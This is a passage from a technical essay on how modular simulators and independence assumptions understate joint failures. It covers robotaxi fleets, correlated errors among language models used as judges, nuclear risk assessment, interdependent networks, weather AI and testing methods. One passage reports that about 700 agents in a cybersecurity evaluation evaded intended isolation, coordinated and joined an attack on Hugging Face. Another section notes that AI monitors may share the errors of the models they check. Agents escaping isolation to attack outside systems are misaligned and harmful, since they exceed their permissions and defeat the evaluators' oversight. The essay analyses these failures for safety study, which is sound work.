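Run-time monitoring is still the most practical of these defences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents built from language models, found that monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production. But its guarantees covered only one step or a short period. In one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

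### Other drivers as separate models

Dalrymple and colleagues describe self-driving cars as one application. Their world model would contain the road layout, the weather, the time of day and behaviour models for other road users. They suggest writing it in a probabilistic programming language such as Scenic, which lets engineers describe random traffic scenes in code.

A simulator that models each road user separately is a factored world model. It can produce a pile-up in which each car brakes too late for the one ahead. But it can't make two drivers brake late because low sun has blinded them both, unless the scene includes the sun and both drivers' models respond to it.

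Separate models can also make collisions look too common. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap, and each car's model independently makes it go first in half of the encounters. Both cars go in 25 percent of simulated encounters, while real drivers often avoid this by watching each other or flashing their lights.

The same issue applies to the car's own sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then the probability that both fail is at most 1/n². Fog that affects both a camera and a laser scanner would make their failures dependent, as the heatwave does for the pumps.

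Dalrymple and colleagues warn that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety estimates from earlier tests. A driver model fitted to recordings from before that change would omit this new coupling between the cars and other drivers, however accurately it reproduced the recordings.

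## Couplings that AI systems create among themselves

Developers usually test one AI system at a time, such as one car's software, one language model or one agent working on a task. But many deployed systems may share a city, a support team or similar training data, and can then fail together even if each passed its own tests. Three documented cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the power cuts, pairs of models and evaluations in which no joint failure occurred.

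### Robotaxis waiting for the same staff

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that a car may also ask a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

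Signals began to fail at about noon, and Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the answers came more slowly. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

To see why the change can be so abrupt, suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and requests arrive at a steady rate.

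| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None |
| 9 | None | None |
| 11 | 30 | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 15 minutes |

When the cars together send fewer than 10 requests a minute, one car's request doesn't delay the others. Above that rate, each request adds six seconds to the wait of every car behind it in the queue. The queue couples the cars even though they don't communicate, just as holding the same bond couples two funds.

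The power cut was a common cause, but a simulator that included it could still miss the jam by giving a link the wrong strength in extreme states. If the simulator turned off every traffic light in the city but kept the usual waiting time for remote help, each simulated car would pause briefly and drive on. To reproduce the jam, it would need a single queue for the whole fleet, a limit on how fast the staff can answer, and a realistic rate of requests at dark signals.

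A simulator would also need to model how stopped cars affect traffic. Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He adds that this may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Tests with a small fleet would probably not have revealed the problem. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set its confirmation rules during early deployment, and these rules had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. An analyst who looked only at the share of signals crossed without trouble could have judged the system reliable.

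Waymo's filing lists 829 vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Not all of these were at dark signals, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than vehicles.

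Even so, according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for first responders, a second shared service, was overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a city official who said that dispatchers had called it 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

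Waymo has since made two changes to address the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and leads to fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

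These are sensible changes, but the blackout marker is itself a shared input, so if someone marks the wrong area, every car there receives the same mistaken information. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much spare capacity the remote service has, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars.

Other conditions can still stop many cars at once. Heavy traffic after the Independence Day fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo vehicles, some of which ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A simulator trained only on blackouts would not have predicted either event.

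### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another because models are faster and cheaper than human reviewers. The second model is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. Their first dataset came from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

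| Dataset | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected if each picked a wrong answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs. Their errors, measured against human ratings, were also highly correlated.

If one Helm model marks another by comparing the other's answers with its own, it will approve about 60 wrong answers for every 100 questions that both get wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges consistently overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they approved shared errors. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't approve a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

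Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.5 percent of false claims. If the first model also made all of the second's errors, the figure would be 5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. The same correlation between errors would give 2.1 percent, so a safety case that multiplied the two error rates would understate the risk by a factor of about four.

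Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each raised agreement on wrong answers by only 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they shared neither. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different model families jointly accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another type, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

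Adding more checkers has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k judges with average error correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

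The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 percent of the time.

This fault is a common-cause failure. Models that answer separately pass nothing to one another, but something leads them to the same mistake. Similar training is a likely explanation, although these studies don't prove it. Some questions may also have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because it looked attractive. But difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain everything.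 In Kohli's main test, it accounted for only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

A simulator of several AI models that check one another's answers would need a variable for whatever causes them all to make the same mistake. Suppose every model gets the same 5 percent of questions wrong for a shared reason, and each also makes independent mistakes that bring its total error rate to 10 percent. Five such models would all be wrong on about 5 percent of questions. A simulator that treated all their errors as independent would put that figure at 0.001 percent, which is 5,000 times too low.

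Measuring the correlation between every pair of models isn't enough to fix this. Take three models that are each wrong on half of the questions:

- In one possible world, either exactly one model is wrong or all three are, and these four outcomes are equally common. All three fail together on a quarter of the questions.
- In another, either no model is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally common outcomes. All three never fail together.

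In both worlds, any two of the models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, so every pairwise correlation is zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails at once.

Chen also found that all 67 models in one test were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas a Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent, and any mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong on that problem.

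How often all the models fail together also depends heavily on the test format. At least one model was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but when the models wrote their own answers to such questions, all of them failed on 12.7 percent. One reason may be that with so many models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly.

Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared mistake. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

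These studies all use questions with known answers or human ratings. They don't measure how often an AI monitor and the AI it watches would overlook the same dangerous action, but they show that developers need to measure this directly rather than assume that a second model fails independently.

### Isolation as an assumption

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, about 1,200 of the agents communicated, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

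The test wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated from each other. A simulator that modelled each agent separately could have described every agent accurately when alone and still given almost no probability to hundreds of them acting together. It would have needed to let one agent's actions influence another's, even though the evaluation was designed to rule this out.

The assumption that agents are isolated also affects how much evidence a test provides. Runs of 1,000 agents can count as 1,000 separate observations of how an agent behaves alone only if the agents cannot influence one another. If they can influence one another, the runs may amount to far fewer independent observations, and they no longer show how an agent behaves alone.

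## Whether modular modelling understates joint failures in general

Anyone who claims that modular simulators understate joint failures in general needs four premises:

1. Rare strong couplings exist in the systems that people simulate.
2. Modular simulators leave these couplings out or make them too weak.
3. The predicted probability of joint failure is then too low.
4. A different kind of model, built from the same information, would come closer to the truth.

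Blackouts, fire sales and the collapse of kelp forests show that such couplings exist, but they don't show how common the couplings are, because investigators mostly study systems that have collapsed. Some barriers hold, as they did for the springtails, and Forbes and Rigobon found little evidence that links between markets strengthen in a crisis.

Modular simulators often omit these couplings, but a modeller who knows about one can include it, as with the heatwave. Whether a simulator omits a coupling therefore depends on what its modellers know and what they usually include. Nuclear engineers began routinely including such couplings decades ago.

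### When a missing link makes the estimate too high

For two components A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two failures tend to coincide and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A model that treats the components as independent leaves out the covariance and just multiplies their failure probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the model underestimates the probability that both fail when the covariance is positive and overestimates it when the covariance is negative.

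Two fuses in series are an example of negative covariance. Suppose each blows in 5 percent of years. A model that treats them as independent predicts that both blow in one year out of 400, but once one fuse blows, the current stops and the other survives.

With more than two components, the pairwise covariances don't determine whether the probability that all of them fail exceeds the product of their separate failure probabilities. It is at least that product if the components are positively associated, meaning that any two quantities that never decrease as more components fail have a covariance of zero or more. Components that share a stress are positively associated if the stress raises all their failure probabilities and they are otherwise independent.

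Positive association lowers the chance that at least one component fails. For the five pumps, the independent model overstates that chance by about 3 percent, although it greatly understates the chance of losing all five. It can therefore be too pessimistic about a production line that needs every pump and too optimistic about a cooling system that needs only one.

Leaving out links that share losses can make a model either understate or overstate joint failures. Suppose two insurers each hold £10 million, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a large loss this year. If they pool their losses, both fail if the total exceeds £20 million, and otherwise both survive.

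| Size of a large loss | Pooling | At least one insurer fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15 million | No | 19% | 1% |
| £15 million | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| £25 million | No | 19% | 1% |
| £25 million | Yes | 19% | 19% |

A simulator that left out the pooling agreement would overstate the chance of any failure by a factor of 19 when losses are £15 million. When losses are £25 million, it would understate the chance of joint failure by the same factor.

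### Two models of linked networks

Two well-known models of linked networks reach different conclusions about whether the links are dangerous. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, consider power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other. A failure spreads as follows:

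1. A random share of the nodes in one network fails, and so do their partners in the other.
2. Any node that is now cut off from the main connected cluster of its own network also fails, along with its partner.
3. The second step repeats until no more nodes fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node within each network, and S the share still working at the end. For large random networks, the equations reduce to

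S = p(1 − e^(−kS)) for a single network

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))² for two interdependent networks

The square appears because a node must now belong to the main cluster in both networks. The table gives the results when each node has four links on average.

| Nodes lost initially | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
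| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and keeps a main cluster until 75 percent of its nodes are lost. The interdependent pair collapses abruptly when the initial loss passes 38.6 percent. An engineer who simulated either network alone would expect more than half of it to be working at a point where both have collapsed.

Studying each network alone could also lead the engineer to choose the wrong design. A single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random failures better than one whose nodes all have similar numbers of links. Buldyrev and colleagues find the reverse for interdependent networks, partly because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

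This model assumes that every dependence is absolute, with no batteries or backup controls. The networks are also always coupled, so the model is about strong couplings in general rather than rare ones.

In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) study links that carry load instead. Units of load arrive at random nodes. When a node exceeds its capacity, it passes one unit to each neighbour, which may overload the neighbours too. A small share of the load disappears along the way. The main simulations use two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node has three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network.

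As the networks gained a few links between them, with p rising from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent, because the other network usually absorbed the excess load. A simulator that left out those links would put this chance at more than three times its true value. Beyond 0.075, large cascades became more common again, as more of them arrived from the other network.

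Across the two networks together, however, the largest cascades grew as p increased, mainly because the new links raised the system's capacity and therefore the load it held. Redirecting existing links instead of adding new ones hardly increased the size of the largest cascades.

The best number of links also differed between unequal networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, large cascades were rarest in the first network at a p of about 0.05 and in the second at about 0.3.

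The load model doesn't follow Kirchhoff's laws, so its numbers don't apply directly to real grids. In the first model, a link spreads failure because a node can't work without its partner, whereas in the load model a link can stop a cascade by carrying away excess load. That benefit lasts until there are so many links that load comes back along them.

### A monolithic model that had never seen a strong cyclone

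Where a modular model understates joint failures, a monolithic one may do no better. Weather forecasting is a good test, because most AI weather models predict the next state of the whole atmosphere from its current state.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the model FourCastNet on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested it on Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the threshold for Category 5 in this dataset was about 970 hectopascals (hPa).

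| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| All tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 removed | Much too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Intensification in that basin, with many storms well below 970 hPa |

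The version trained without strong tropical cyclones forecast ordinary weather and weaker storms about as well as the others, so its average score did not reveal its errors on strong ones. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

Its training data included equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, probably because contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat released by condensing moisture drives tropical cyclones. Strong cyclones from another ocean helped because they work in the same way.

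FourCastNet was not built from separate components, but it still failed when its training data lacked the relevant events, as did the robot simulators trained without any falls.

### What newer weather models can do

AI weather models have improved considerably since then, and researchers have disagreed about how well they handle extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with a leading physics-based one. The AI models were usually more accurate overall but less accurate on local records for heat, cold and wind, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

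These AI models were deterministic, meaning that each gave a single forecast. Training on squared error makes such a model predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the best single forecast by this standard is 39. If the record is 40, the model would not predict a new record, even though the chance of one is 50 percent.

Newer AI models avoid this problem by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 to 45 percent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 percent, but the AI ensembles still scored better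 overall on extremes.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length. The ensembles' advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Changing which dataset was treated as the truth could reverse the ranking of the deterministic models.

Even deterministic AI weather forecasts may contain more information about extremes than their raw values suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model's forecasts in the same way and then finds that two of the three AI models do better than the physics-based one in most settings.

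*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI ensemble predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, but predicted peak winds that were too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones to address this problem. It predicted intensity more accurately than a specialised hurricane model. Its forecasts of rapid intensification reached 0.5 on a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms, compared with just under 0.3 for leading models.

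This is strong evidence that a monolithic model can forecast extremes well. It doesn't overturn the FourCastNet result, because none of these studies removed every comparable event from the training data. Weather that sets a record in one town may be ordinary elsewhere, so a model may have trained on similar events.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined such a case, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum for the area in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The wind and the humidity were each within their local range, but the combination was new to the area. Similar storms had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned from those. They found no evidence that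 the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

### Extremes that never occurred together

The best argument for using a modular model is that it can predict the effect of two extremes that never occur together in its data. Suppose a town has 10,000 days of records, with 20 days of extreme rain and 15 days when its drainage pump was broken, but none with both. A monolithic model has no example of the combination, but a modular model can learn from the rainy days how much water arrives and from the other days how much the pump removes. It then combines the two and correctly predicts a flood.

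The same model can still be wrong about how often extreme rain and pump failure coincide. If it treats them as independent, their joint probability is 0.002 × 0.0015, or three in a million a day, which is about once in 900 years. But suppose extreme rain also cuts off the pump's electricity one time in ten. The town would then flood about once in 14 years, and a record with 20 extreme storms would still have a 12 percent chance of containing no such power cut.

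A monolithic model can also help researchers find events that have not been observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. This suggests that such a storm is possible, but doesn't show how likely it is.

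Unlike the box-pushing experiments, none of these weather studies trained both kinds of model on the same data, so they can't show which approach is better.

### How nuclear engineers repaired the independence assumption

Nuclear safety analysts have used modular models for half a century. A probabilistic risk assessment combines the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often a reactor's core will be severely damaged. Since a reactor has several copies of each important safety system, the estimate depends heavily on whether those copies fail independently.

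The simplest repair is the beta-factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting all its copies at once. If each of two pumps fails to start with probability q, the probability that both fail is

(1 − β)²q² + βq

Suppose q is 0.001 and β is 5 percent. The probability that both pumps fail is one in a million if failures are independent, but 51 in a million under the beta-factor model. Adding a third pump would reduce the independent estimate to one in a billion but leave the beta-factor estimate at about 50 in a million, because the third pump is exposed to the same common causes.

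The beta-factor can also overcorrect, because it assumes that a common cause disables every copy. In the five-pump example, about 4.8 percent of each pump's failures happen on stress days. A beta-factor of that size would overstate the probability of losing all five pumps by a factor of 16, since the stress disables each pump only half the time. More detailed methods, such as the alpha-factor model, use separate probabilities for two, three or more copies failing together.

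Analysts estimate these factors by pooling data from many plants. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the US data come from operators' reports to the regulator and two industry databases of equipment failures, and the 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. The laboratory also publishes generic starting estimates in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*.

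Pooling records across plants gives an analyst some evidence about failures that a single plant may never have had. It works less well for a hazard specific to one site. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down. An analyst would have learned little about that risk from records of pump failures at other plants.

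### Predicted risk and operating experience

The US government's Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. A review committee led by Harold Lewis later recommended checking such estimates against real events. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) did so using operators' reports from 1969 to 1979.

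Core damage is too rare to count directly, so their method also uses near misses. An event that had a 10 percent chance of ending in core damage counts as a tenth of an accident. Ten such events in 1,000 reactor-years would imply a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years.

Novak's memo for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, gives the result as between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. An industry report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, had argued that the study was probably too pessimistic and, at most, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

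This comparison is weaker evidence against modular models than it first appears. The estimate includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and one real accident has a large effect on a total for only a few hundred reactor-years. That accident involved a loss of feedwater, a valve that stuck open and operator mistakes, so its cause wasn't simply identical components failing together. The analysts also needed a model of the remaining safety systems to estimate how close each near miss came to disaster.

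Later evidence is mixed too. In *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1989), a critique commissioned by Greenpeace, Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues argued that analysts added dependent failures as an afterthought and that treating them incompletely probably made core-damage estimates too low. They also noted that different teams studying the same system could get results several orders of magnitude apart.

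On the other side, NRC (1998) found that one major type of reactor had fewer serious near misses than the other, as the risk assessments had predicted. This supports using the assessments to compare designs. It doesn't test their absolute risk estimates, since an error that affected both types equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

### The claim that survives

The unconditional claim is false, because some missing links make a modular model overstate joint failures, and modellers can include the dangerous ones if they know about them. A narrower claim follows from the mathematics. A modular model that treats components as independent, given the variables it includes, will understate the chance that they all fail together if

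- it has the right failure rate for each component, and
- the failures are still positively associated once those variables are known.

The understatement matters most when safety depends on redundancy. Backup systems often share a site, a design, a maintenance team or a power supply, so it is reasonable to assume by default that their failures are positively associated. The excess variation in the sizes of the simulated Texas cascades is consistent with this. But nobody has measured how often the conditions hold in a representative set of real systems.

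Assuming independence also understates joint failures by a larger factor when components are more reliable, unless engineers reduce the common causes as well. Under the beta-factor model, an estimate that assumes two components fail independently is too low by a factor of (1 − β)² + β/q, where q is each component's failure probability and β is the share of its failures that come from common causes. With β at 5 percent, this factor is only 1.4 for components that fail one time in ten, but about 500 for those that fail one time in 10,000.

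## How to test a modular simulator for missing couplings

Engineers and researchers need different tests. An engineer who relies on one simulator needs to find the couplings it lacks, while a researcher who wants to know whether modular simulators as a class understate joint failures needs to compare many models with a known truth.

### Errors that coincide

If a factored model is right, its modules' errors should be independent of one another. An engineer can check this on any log of real operation:

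1. At each step, give every module the real current state and record its prediction.
2. Turn each outcome into a residual. For a component that either fails or doesn't, the residual is 1 − p after a failure and −p otherwise, where p is the predicted failure probability.
3. For each pair of modules, multiply the two residuals and average the product over the log. The result should be close to zero.

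An average over all steps can hide a rare coupling, so counting the steps on which two modules both have extreme errors is a much better test than correlating the errors. Suppose the errors of two temperature modules are unrelated except on one step in 10,000, when both are among their largest 1 percent. In a log of a million steps, this raises the correlation between the errors to only 0.0007, and chance alone typically produces about 0.001. But it doubles the number of steps on which both errors are among their largest 1 percent, from about 100 to about 200, while chance would typically change that number by only 10.

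The choice of statistic matters for yes-or-no failures too. Two of the five pumps that share a heatwave have a correlation of only 0.024, but the odds that one fails are about 25 times higher on days when the other does. Different failure rates also limit how high the correlation can be. If one component fails 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent, their correlation can't exceed 0.30, even if the second never fails without the first.

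This can make the less dependent of two pairs look more dependent, as Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* when they compared AI agents with different failure rates. In their main experiment, they gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of language-model agents in which the first agent hands its work to the second. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the dependence, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

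Even with the right statistic, ten years of logs from one site may not be enough to reveal the coupling. Over ten years, the five pumps have a 28 percent chance of at least one day with two or more failures. Under the independent model that chance is 4 percent, so one such day is suggestive but not conclusive. A day with three failures would be very strong evidence, since its chance over ten years is one in 24,000 under the independent model, but only about 17 percent of ten-year logs would contain one. Pooling the logs of 100 similar sites works much better. The engineer should then find about 33 days with two or more failures, compared with 4 under the independent model.

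Checking many pairs also produces false alarms. A simulator with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of them by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent, the engineer should flag a pair only if its result is at least 4.3 standard deviations above expectation.

Dependent residuals show that the model is wrong, but not whether it is missing a link, missing a common cause or using the wrong strength for an existing link. To look for a missing link from one step to the next, the engineer can test whether a component's next state still depends on a variable outside its parent list once every other variable is known. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) states that this test identifies every link correctly if the components' next states are independent given the current state and action,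 and if no two effects cancel exactly. An unmodelled heatwave violates the first condition, and the whelks whose effects on mussels averaged out could come close to violating the second.

The test must also give enough weight to rare states. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one type of learned model tends to miss dependencies that "are necessary but happen infrequently", while another type adds false ones. Running the test separately on the most extreme few percent of states makes it less likely to miss rare dependencies, but leaves fewer rows to learn from.

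Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if an engineer uses the wrong copula to model a dependence and calculate the joint failure probability, collecting more data makes the resulting guarantee less trustworthy, because the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong value. They instead consider every joint distribution consistent with the measured frequencies and report the worst case. For a four-stage pipeline, using 14 measured quantities instead of 10 raised the reliability they could guarantee from 25 to 41 percent.

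### Testing combinations on purpose

Combinatorial testing deliberately creates combinations of conditions that have not yet occurred, which residual checks do not cover. It relies on the observation that most software failures involve only a few factors, such as low pressure together with high volume.

For six kinds of software, the table shows the share of failures that involved no more than a given number of factors. The data come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010).

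| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

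Researchers had planted the collision-avoidance errors, while the rest occurred naturally. Testing only pairs would have missed between 3 and 47 percent of the failures.

The number of combinations grows quickly. This is how long it would take to test every combination of faults among 100 modules, at ten minutes per test:

| Modules at fault together | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 34 days |
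| 3 | 161,700 | 3 years |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 75 years |

Testers can save most of this time with a covering array, a list of tests that sets every parameter at once and so covers many combinations per test. For ten on-off settings, 13 tests cover every combination of any three, whereas trying all possible settings takes 1,024. The number of tests grows in proportion to

vᵗ log n

where v is the number of values per parameter, t is the number of parameters in each combination and n is the total number of parameters. Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover every triple of 34 on-off settings, so 100 settings should need roughly 43.

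Covering arrays work less well for faults, because each test would put about half of the modules in a failed state. A power grid with half of its lines switched off blacks out, and engineers can't tell which three lines mattered. Covering arrays suit conditions that a system can withstand many of at once, such as warm weather, high demand or an old software version. For faults, an engineer has to test small groups separately and judge which to try first.

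It is also unclear whether failures in physical systems involve so few factors. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that failures involving many factors may be rare in software because few branches in a program depend on many variables. Of 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, 98 percent involved three variables or fewer. But the voltage in a power grid depends on the sum of thousands of contributions. In the Iberian blackout, the combined effect of all the rooftop solar panels mattered, but the effect of any six would not have.

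Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe two further limits in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. The method may be less effective when failures depend on the order of events, and the tester must choose a few representative values for continuous variables. If a coupling switches on at 435 kV and the tester tries only 400 and 430 kV, the tests will miss it. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, also warns that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

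### Searching inside the simulator

A simulator can contain a dangerous coupling that ordinary runs almost never activate. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals in searching for failures: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure.

Plain simulation is very inefficient for the third. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 1 percent takes about ten million samples. Importance sampling instead draws runs from an altered distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the original distribution p. It then corrects for the change by weighting each run:

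estimate = (1/n) Σₖ 1[run k ends in failure] × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)

Here n is the number of runs, xₖ is everything random that happened in run k, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

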